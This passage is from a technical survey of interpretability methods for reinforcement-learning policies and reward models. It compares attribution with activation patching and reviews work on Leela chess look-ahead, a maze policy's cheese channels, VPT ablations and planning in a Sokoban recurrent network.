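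Some work applies Shapley values to "multi-action" policies, meaning policies that choose one action from several options, not policies whose actions have several components. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 to explain policies with two possible actions. It calculates Shapley values for the input features, then fits a linear model to the boundary between the actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to more than two actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine, they grouped the vectors of Shapley values into nine clusters and found a boundary point for each of the 36 pairs of clusters. They then ran the original policy at those points and fitted simpler models to the actions it output.

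In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary points and trained the simpler models on all the states the agent visited. They tested policies with four, nine and 18 possible actions. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a spacecraft using one of four engine commands, logistic regression kept 99.1% of one agent's return by scoring each command separately. Linear regression, which predicted the command's number, got −258.1%. Qian and colleagues call this approach ill-posed. The numbers have no meaningful order. For example, averaging the left engine (1) and the right engine (3) gives the main engine (2).

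Their Shapley definition for deterministic policies has the same weakness because it averages the actions themselves. Averaging makes sense for SILVER's two actions, numbered −1 and 1, but not for a longer list. Their other definition avoids the problem by using the probability of a particular action. An analyst could apply it to a factorised policy by choosing a target action for each head, but neither paper tests such a policy.

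One of their agents always took the same action in two of the games, and its Shapley values were negligible there. Direct attribution could still give large scores on such a policy, because it explains why the chosen action beats another, even if the choice never changes.

### Testing attribution on reward models

Attribution would be useful if it could identify the most important components, because it is much faster than changing each one in turn. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on two reward models, which score responses to help train language models. Both have a language model's trunk but replace its vocabulary output with a numerical head. Skywork outputs a single score, while ArmoRM outputs 19 scores for different objectives and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt.

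Nadaf splits the score in the same way as a logit, into one part from the input embedding and one from each attention and feed-forward sublayer in the network's 32 layers. Nadaf treats the final normalisation as part of the head's weights but doesn't apply it to the individual parts, so they don't add up exactly to the score the model outputs.

Nadaf first used the running sum as a lens on about 695 pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses per model. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size about 90–93% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this happened at 64–78%, with much more variation between pairs, which Nadaf attributes to its multiple objectives. But Nadaf applied the lens to ArmoRM using the average of its 19 weight vectors, without the prompt-dependent weights, so the result describes a score the model doesn't output. Averaging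 also hides components that raise one objective and lower another, as B does in the toy table. The library can apply the lens to each of the 19 directions separately, which would be a better comparison with a factorised policy.

Direct attribution attributed most of the effect to the end of the network. The last feed-forward sublayer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. Nadaf then patched each of the 64 sublayers in turn, replacing its output on the preferred response with its output on the dispreferred one. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution scores and the patching effects, with one pair per category.

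| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Direct attribution failed to predict which sublayers mattered most under patching. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward sublayers had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward sublayers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09).

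Some disagreement is inevitable because early layers affect the output mainly through later ones, and direct attribution omits these indirect effects. Correlations across all components can also be low because many components barely affect the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.39 between a different attribution method and patching in a language model. About 900 of the 1,024 attention heads had negligible effects, so small amounts of noise could change their order.

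### Does redundancy explain the gap?

Nadaf attributes the small effect of replacing a late sublayer to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward sublayer, since only the final normalisation and the head come after it.

A simpler explanation is the patching procedure. Attribution measures contributions at the final token, whereas patching replaces activations from the first token up to the length of the shorter sequence. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the preferred response's final token keeps its original activations. Patching the last feed-forward sublayer then has no effect on the score, however much that sublayer contributes. In early layers, patching can combine one word's embedding with the first layer's output for a different word. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between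 helpfulness responses, so it probably reflects damage to the computation as well as a change in preference.

The two methods can also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that patching measures how much a component's output differs between two inputs, while ablation measures the output's level on one input. A component that contributes 5 to both responses has a large direct attribution on each, but swapping its outputs changes nothing. A fair comparison of direct attribution with patching uses the difference between the component's contributions to the two responses, which Nadaf's library can also calculate.

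In another of Nadaf's experiments, the output weights did predict a causal effect. Nadaf added vectors for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to Skywork's residual stream. The reward changed by about 2.9 times each vector's cosine similarity with the output weights. This suggests that similarity to the output weights is informative when later layers don't change a vector's effect much.

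In language models, later layers often change the effect of ablating a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct contribution with the effect of ablating that layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. For most layers and prompts, the effect of ablation was smaller than the direct contribution. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.2, so other components compensate for the remaining 0.3.

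This doesn't necessarily mean that the network contains spare copies. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons while four language models judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in proportion to the change. Sixteen of these reinforced the signal. The other 52 had been opposing it and opposed it less as it weakened, which can look like a backup switching on.

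In a factorised policy, the same component can counteract one head and reinforce another. Suppose B's output in the toy policy depends on h1, with B subtracting half of h1 from h1 and adding all of h1 to h2. With A in place, h1 is 2, so B still writes (−1, 2). Without A, h1 is 0, so B writes nothing and the final vector is (0, −1).

| Effect of A | Left minus right | Fire minus hold | Sum over heads |
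|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Effect of removing A | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Direct attribution overstates A's importance for movement and understates it for firing. These errors mostly cancel in the sum, so an analyst should compare attribution with ablation separately for each head.

It is unclear how much compensation to expect in policies. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so avoiding dropout doesn't rule it out. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths have more room to compensate when the output is a single score than when it covers a vocabulary. If so, a policy with only a few action outputs might show more compensation than a language model, but Nadaf didn't run the same test on a language model.

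Small networks have fewer paths that could compensate for an ablated component. In Joseph's one-layer agent, ablating an attention head also reduced the feed-forward sublayer's contribution in the same direction, so the sublayer had been amplifying the head's effect. Direct attribution was also consistent with ablation in a transformer that solves Sudoku. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that one attention head lowers the scores of digits already present in its group of columns. Ablating the head raised the scores of illegal moves in those columns by 1.43, and slightly lowered them in a control comparison.

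Studies of reinforcement-learning agents often measure an agent's overall success instead of its individual actions. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that disabling a module of a policy network reduced the policy's return by 36% on average, while reversing the signs of the module's parameters reduced it by 73%. In *Prism* (2026), removing a game-playing agent's most frequently used concept lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points, but removing a concept used half as often lowered it by 48.2 points. Frequent use therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept is important. However, these results don't show whether the network compensated for a removed component or the agent recovered later in the game.

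The VPT result, in which ablating a single attention output changed actions only when the agent was uncertain, is also ambiguous. Other components might compensate for the ablation, or the agent might be so confident that a real change in the logits barely affects the probabilities. Measuring logit differences would help distinguish these explanations. The last-layer components that write directly to the final sum are the best place to start, because only the normalisation and the head can respond to a change there. If direct attribution and patching disagree on those components after the analyst has accounted for the normalisation and the head, the likely cause is a mismatch in what the two methods measure or an error in the code.

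## Swapping activations within one decision

Activation patching includes a component's effects on later components, which direct attribution leaves out. Each experiment combines two runs. For an agent, each run starts from a state of the world, such as a chess position or a maze, instead of a sentence.

An analyst can swap activations in either direction. In the Eiffel Tower example, Zhang and Nanda copied from the original run into the changed one. Studies of chess and maze agents have mostly copied the other way, from a changed state into the original run, to see whether the original action disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ if, for example, two components each carry an enemy's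 position and either is enough to aim the gun. Restoring one of them then restores the aim, but corrupting only one has no effect.

### Building a matched pair of states

The two states should differ only in something the decision depends on. If they differ in many ways, most activations differ too, and we learn little about any particular computation by swapping them.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues generated such pairs automatically to test whether Leela's network works out future moves before choosing the current one. They needed small edits to the board that would ruin a line of play without making its first move look bad at a glance, so they filtered the edits using a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters compared with 109 million in Leela's.

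For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred edited boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an edit only if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the previously best move fell below 10%.
- The weaker network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's estimate of the player's prospects (win probability minus loss probability) rose by no more than 0.1, since a larger rise usually meant that the edit had created an even better move.

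They chose the remaining edit that changed the weaker network's move distribution least. They also used the weaker network to filter the puzzles, keeping about 22,500 of 900,000. In the puzzles they kept, Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to each of the player's correct moves, while the weaker network assigned each at most 10%.

Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, and it is hard to invent a plausible history for an edited board, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to play equally well without the history. This wouldn't work for an agent that needs memory, such as VPT. Otherwise, the method requires only an environment that a program can edit and a weaker policy, which could be an earlier checkpoint of the same agent.

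The choice of edit also determines what patching can find. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three attention heads copy the answer into the output. Patching missed most of them when the second "John" was changed, but almost every version of the method found all three when the two names at the start were changed. For an agent, removing an enemy would help locate where the network represents the enemy's presence, while moving the enemy would help locate where it represents the enemy's direction.

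### Choosing what to swap

Leela has a separate vector for each square, so an analyst can swap one square's vector after one layer. A convolutional network has a stack of grids called channels, each of which measures one feature at every location in the image. An analyst can swap one location in all the channels to test what the network represents there, or swap one channel at all locations to test where the network represents a particular feature. In VPT's transformer, each position is a whole frame, so an analyst has to swap particular attention heads or individual numbers instead.

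In some robot policies, researchers can also intervene between the vision-language model and the module that produces the actions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) replaces the information that reaches selected blocks of the action module, without changing the vision-language model's computation, to test which blocks use that information.

Smaller swaps locate an effect more precisely but require more computation. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* points out, every measurement takes another forward pass.

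### Measuring every action head

A patch meant to change one action component can change the others too. In the earlier variant of the toy policy, B subtracts half of h1 from h1 and adds all of h1 to h2. In the original state, A writes (2, 0) and B writes (−1, 2). In a second state, A writes (−2, 0), so B writes (1, −2), and the agent tends to move right and hold fire. The table shows the logit differences after copying each component's output from the second state into the original run.

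| Copied from the second state | Left minus right | Fire minus hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A's output | −2 | −4 |
| B's output | 6 | 0 |

Copying A's output reproduces the second state's action exactly, because B then responds to the copied output. Copying B's output makes the agent prefer left even more strongly, although that output comes from a state in which the agent would go right. B's output normally offsets part of A's effect, but here the copied output adds to that effect. Copying B's output also lowers the probability of firing from 0.881 to 0.5, which an analyst who measured only movement would miss.

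On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the second state's output, copying B's output scores −1 for movement and 0.33 for firing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside 0 to 1 because an intervention can overshoot or push the network the opposite way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a table with a row for each patch and a column for each measure. A policy with several heads needs columns for each head.

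If a policy generates its actions from random noise, the runs must also use the same noise. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* does this, converts the predicted commands into the robot's path through space, and measures how far the path shifts. A patch that only made the gripper open too early would not change the path, so it would need a separate measure.

### Future moves in Leela

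Jenner and colleagues patched the activations at one square at a time after each layer and measured the drop in the best move's log-odds. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The edited board differs from the original only at h6. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, since that is where the inputs differ. In the middle layers, h4 has the largest effect, even though the rook won't arrive there until White's next turn. In the late layers, g6 has the largest effect, since the move head uses that square to score the knight move.

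The average over all the puzzles follows the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the destination of the player's second move lowered the best move's log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the edited square and the destinations of the player's first two moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Taking the largest of 61 effects makes this a demanding comparison, so the second move's destination seems to hold unusually important information.

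Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. They patched whole attention heads, and the results pointed to head 12 in layer 12. One attention entry in this head links the second move's destination to the first move's. Sandmann and colleagues later cut the same entry in Leela's forgotten puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues set it to zero, the best move's log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together.

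Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela uses the consequences of the second move. They identified 78 attention heads whose patterns resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second move's destination square. The best move's log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use the consequences of the second move in many puzzles, even where the single attention entry matters little.

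These results apply best to sacrifices. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where cutting the single entry mattered less than cutting all the other entries.

Jenner and colleagues paired these interventions with a probe for the player's second move, and *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses the same combination on networks that solve routing problems.

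### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work by sorting puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate. Head 17 in the same layer seemed to play a similar role in longer lines without checkmate. No single head stood out when the first three moves, counting both sides, all landed on different squares.

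Cruz reports that the network looks ahead up to the player's fourth move, which is the seventh move when again counting both sides. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the destination of the player's third move had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle, but the effect for the fourth move was small. A probe for the fourth move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

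Probes could predict the opponent's replies accurately, but patching activations on the destination squares of those replies had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's moves landed on the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. A target based on that move's log-odds could therefore miss the network's representation of the reply.

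Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability, and chose board edits that suited both lines of play. Patching the activations at the destination square of the player's second move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers alternative sequences of moves.

This result is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along both lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares them before the output. If two moves each have a probability of 50%, lowering one logit by 1 raises the other move's probability to 73%, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1. The groups in the published results also had only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

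### The cheese channels of a maze policy

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional policy with 3.5 million parameters and five actions. Its training mazes always had cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The most informative place to study it is the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

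About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at the activations and found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced all 11 with activations from other mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place swap is a control because it also combines activations from two mazes, so the difference suggests that the channels affect the action largely through the location of the cheese.

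A broader test gave weaker results. Over all the open squares in 30 mazes, they measured the average change in action probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved, but most of their effect remained when it didn't. Averaging over the whole maze probably hides some of the difference, since the cheese should matter little where both goals lie in the same direction. Even so, it seems that either the channels also carry other information or the network responds to the mismatch itself.

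Mini and colleagues also edited the activations by hand. Setting one number in one channel to 5.5 often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze, although some places were much harder to target than others. To compare interventions, they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to each target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step averages, so they don't give the chance of reaching the target. A probability of 0.695 at each of 20 steps multiplies to less than 0.1%. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

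Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, with the agent at the start in both. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there when added but did not repel the agent when subtracted. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

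The arithmetic may help explain why subtracting the cheese vector works but adding it doesn't. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the layer would have without cheese, so the intervention is ordinary patching from a matched state. Adding the vector doubles the signal for cheese, which may create a combination of activations that no real maze produces.

### Single attention outputs in VPT

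Jucys and colleagues avoided the problem of matched pairs by using ablation. They recorded 300 frames (15 seconds) in which VPT runs up to the villager under the leaves, punches it, and looks up to chop the logs above. Replaying the same frames always gave the same action probabilities, so there was no sampling noise.

This version of VPT has four attention layers with 16 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers, for a total of 8,192. On every frame, Jucys and colleagues set each number to zero in turn and recorded the new action probabilities, for about 2.5 million ablations in total. They had noticed no large differences between replacing a number with zero and replacing it with an average.

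They then took the largest change in the probability of attacking on each frame and found that single ablations matter only when the agent is uncertain. When the probability was near 0% or 100%, the ablations did almost nothing. VPT often attacks with a probability above 99.99% when a tree is directly in front of it.

On a frame that Jucys and colleagues examined in detail, the most influential outputs in the first layer came from head 0.9 (head 9 of layer 0), which an earlier study, *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), had also singled out. They report that replacing the head's output with its average significantly changed the logit difference between attacking and not attacking, but didn't affect how well the agent completed its task.

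### When a confident decision hides an effect

The table shows how much an agent's confidence can hide. In each row, an ablation lowers the log-odds of attacking by 1.

| Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.97% | −0.02 points | −0.0002 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 points | −0.62 |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | −0.006 points | −1.00 |

Jucys and colleagues considered this problem and repeated their analysis with log-probabilities. The pattern was almost identical, so they concluded that the scaling of probabilities couldn't fully explain it. But log-probability also flattens when the probability is near 100%, as the first row shows. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of saturation. Log-probability remains sensitive near 0%, and the new analysis did show some effect there, at the start of the episode. Their check therefore doesn't rule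 out that ablations also change the network's preferences when it is nearly certain to attack. The log-odds of attacking against all other options would be sensitive at both ends, if the software stores the probabilities precisely enough.

The finding is still correct about behaviour, because an agent that attacks with a probability of 99.97% instead of 99.99% will almost always do the same thing. This may also explain why ablating head 0.9 changed the logits but not task completion. To find the components that influence a decision, an analyst can use log-odds or choose states in which the agent is undecided. For example, when there is a villager under leaves on each side of VPT, it goes left about as often as right.

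Each ablation also targeted only one output, and a confident decision may depend on many outputs that each contribute a little. Ablating whole heads or groups of outputs would show whether their effects add up.

### Activations the network never produces

Patching can also create activations that don't occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has two numbers and always lies within a distance r of some centre. Measured from the centre, one run gives (r, 0) and a second gives (0, r). Copying the first number from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the normal range. They prove that some swaps will leave the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. In the toy policy,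 copying B's output gives h1 = 3, although h1 ends at 1 in one state and −1 in the other.

An unusual activation is harmless for many purposes if what is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also turn on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that separates two classes, then add the average difference between the classes to the activations of one class. The decision flips, as expected if the difference captured how the network separates the classes. For one of the two inputs, however, the flip comes entirely from a unit that is never active on a natural input. The experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for that input.

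They also show that a patch can leave the decision unchanged in one context and change it in another. In a policy with several heads, a patch that leaves movement unchanged may still affect firing, so checking only movement can miss its effect.

Swapping an entire layer from another real state avoids unnatural mixtures, but it can't show which part of the layer matters. Smaller swaps mix activations from two states, so they need controls for the disruption this may cause. In the maze study, swaps between mazes with the cheese in the same place give a rough estimate of that disruption. In the chess study, swaps at most other squares had much smaller effects, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation. This control is imperfect because activations at those squares may also differ less between the two boards.

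The risk is greater when an analyst adds a multiplied difference between activations instead of copying an activation. Jucys and colleagues took the difference between VPT's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, and added three times that difference to one layer. The agent kept punching the air and could no longer achieve its earlier goals. Subtracting the same amount stopped it from punching a tree in front of it. The vector affected attacking in both directions, but the loss of other abilities suggests that adding it also disrupted much else.

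Nadaf's library, reward-lens, tries to detect unnatural activations automatically. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the average μ of normal ones, taking their covariance Σ into account:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

By default, it flags any activation with D above 2, and treats the flagged patch as a likely problem if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. But for normally distributed activations with n numbers, D is typically about √n, or 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers, so by this formula almost every natural activation would exceed 2. An analyst should set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. Effect size is also a poor test, because a large effect may be genuine, and a patch with a small effect may cause changes that appear only in other situations.

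Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem in methods that learn which directions to swap, by adding a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same properties. On an artificial task, training on this penalty alone reduced a measure of the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller mismatch makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. They recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

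## Swapping memory between timesteps

Swaps within one timestep don't change anything at the agent's earlier timesteps. With a language model, an analyst can also overwrite the vector at an early token and measure the effect at a later one, because the model uses vectors at earlier tokens to compute those at later tokens. For an agent, the obvious counterpart to an early token is an early timestep. Whether the analogy holds depends on the agent's memory state, which is whatever its network carries from one timestep to the next.

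### Three kinds of memory

Some policies keep no memory between timesteps, so each action depends only on the current observation. Patching activations at timestep 10 can change the action at that timestep, but it can affect timestep 11 only through that action's effect on the environment. An analyst can still copy activations from timestep 10 into timestep 40, but the network processes the two timesteps as separate inputs, so this is ordinary patching between two states and shows nothing about memory.

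A recurrent policy updates its memory state as

s_t = g(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the observation and the action head reads s_t. Everything the network retains from the past is in s_{t−1}. If an analyst replaces all of it with the state from another run, the network does exactly what it would have done after going through that other run and then receiving x_t. If the action probabilities stay the same, the two pasts are interchangeable for that decision. If they change, the past matters, but the swap doesn't show which part of it. Swapping only some of the state can narrow this down, although the numbers left in place may hold copies of the same information.

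A transformer over past frames is the closest to a language model. Each layer caches vectors for recent frames, so an analyst can replace one frame's entries or stop an attention head from reading them. However, some of the frame's influence can remain. If frame 51 has already attended to frame 50, frame 51's entries in higher layers include information from frame 50. Replacing frame 50's entries therefore measures only what later frames read from them after the swap. To measure frame 50's whole influence, the analyst has to change the picture at frame 50 and rerun the network from there.

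A one-number memory shows how a swap plays out over time. Suppose the toy policy has a memory m that halves at each timestep and adds a signal from the current frame:

m_t = m_{t−1}/2 + x_t.

The signal is positive if an enemy is in view on the left, negative if one is in view on the right, and 0 otherwise. The move head uses m in place of h1, so left minus right is 2m. If an enemy appears on the left with x = 2 and then vanishes, m is 2, then 1, then 0.5. If we replace the 1 with the −1 from a run where the enemy was on the right, the next value is −0.5 and the agent's preference reverses. But if the enemy then reappears on the left, m becomes 1.75 instead of 2.25, so the swap has little effect.

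### The Sokoban network

The most detailed work on a recurrent agent's memory uses Sokoban, a puzzle game on a small grid. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network, which they called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs the whole stack three times per timestep. Each layer keeps two grids of numbers, a cell state c and a hidden state h, with 32 channels for every square of the board. On each pass, the layer updates them as

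c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c),

where ⊙ again multiplies number by number. Small convolutions compute the gates f, i, j and o from the encoded observation, the layer's own previous h, and the h of the layer below. The bottom layer receives the top layer's h from the previous pass instead. After the third pass, a small fully connected network turns the top layer's h into action probabilities and a value estimate.

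The c and h of all three layers then carry over to the next timestep. On a 10 by 10 board, they contain 19,200 numbers, and a full memory swap has to replace them all. The same grids also carry information between the three passes within a timestep, so a patch counts as a memory swap only if it is made after the third pass. A patch made after the first or second pass is a swap within one decision.

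Extra passes help the agent. When Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. To choose those levels, they trained a smaller DRC whose memory they reset at every timestep, and selected levels that it failed ten times in a row. This policy still solved about 95% of ordinary levels. The selection affects most later results, because ablating memory probably does more damage on levels that are hard to solve without it than on ordinary levels.

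### Finding and rewriting plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the memory of a DRC(3,3) agent. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 cell-state numbers at that square after the third pass. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and including the neighbouring squares helped little, so the memory stores these predictions at the matching squares. Drawn on the board, the predicted pushes usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

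The routes develop over time. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 passes, although the board hadn't changed. They also built levels in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but had to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is what one would expect if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

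They edited these plans to test whether the agent uses them. A probe has a vector for each answer it can give, and adding that vector to the cell state at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In another 200 levels, they did the same for a box with two routes to a target. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, it also gives results for vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

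| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, with wide variation between them, so disruption alone can push the agent off the short route. The trained vectors did much better, especially in the third layer.

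These edits show that the plans affect behaviour, but not that an edited plan stays in memory once the edits stop. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every timestep, and the direction edit until the agent or box had passed the square. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that after similar edits stopped, the agent usually worked out and followed a better plan if the edited one was worse than the alternatives. On a nearly empty level, it followed four steps of edits and then took a shorter route. When two routes were equally good, editing the first step was enough to determine which one it took. The edited plans may not have lasted because new observations can undo a change to the memory, as in the toy policy, or because the edits covered only one square at a time and left the rest of the old plan in place.

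The two studies' results for the agent's own route differ, probably mostly because they tested it under different conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that editing the predicted direction of the agent's next step produced the intended move only 7.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for edits to a box's direction. They tested random moments in hard levels, when the agent is often pushing a box and the plan for the box determines where the agent walks. The levels with two walking routes test the agent's route when the agent is free to choose it.

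A network without memory can work out the same plan again at every timestep, so a stable plan isn't evidence of memory. The 2024 study also trained a residual network with no memory, which solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3). A probe on all the residual network's layers predicted future pushes about as well as the probe on DRC did. The plan improved across layers but not across timesteps. Bush and colleagues found similar improvement across layers in a memoryless network with 24 blocks, where the probe for pushes improved until about layer 10 and the probe for the agent's steps until about layer 16.

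Changing the board during play gives better evidence of memory. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five of their published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished. An analyst could test this by replacing the agent's whole memory with one from a run in which the wall was never there. If the agent then took the shortcut, its old memory would be the reason it had kept to the longer route.

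### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that an analyst can read these plans without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state in the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study. Twenty channels mark the squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction, ten do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, four mark the next move at the agent's square, four spread that move across the board for the output network, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

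Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a route. The encoder activates a few squares beside the boxes and targets. The weights between path channels then extend these segments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one route remains. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression and tested the network on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

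In another experiment, they wrote a plan into the memory before the first timestep. The level had a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and the plan included all but two squares of each. The agent took the longer route. When the plan instead left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the agent took the shorter route. The agent therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is normally the shortest. This is only one level, but changing the memory there overrode the agent's usual preference for the shorter route.

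### Removing what a channel has stored

The toy memory shows why ablating a channel is a poor test of whether it stores anything. If an enemy stays in view on the left with x = 1, m settles at 2, with 1 carried over and 1 from the current frame. Zeroing only the carried-over part leaves 1, the value m had when the enemy first appeared. Zeroing m itself removes the current frame's contribution too and gives 0, which normally means there is no enemy. The policy never encounters a 0 in this channel while an enemy is on the left of the screen.

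Taufeeque and colleagues used a version of the gentler method in 2025. They set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation alone. The channel still received whatever the encoder and the unmodified channels could supply in one step, but it could not store information for longer than that. They measured how much the solve rate on medium levels fell relative to the original network.

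| Channels that lost their stored values | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

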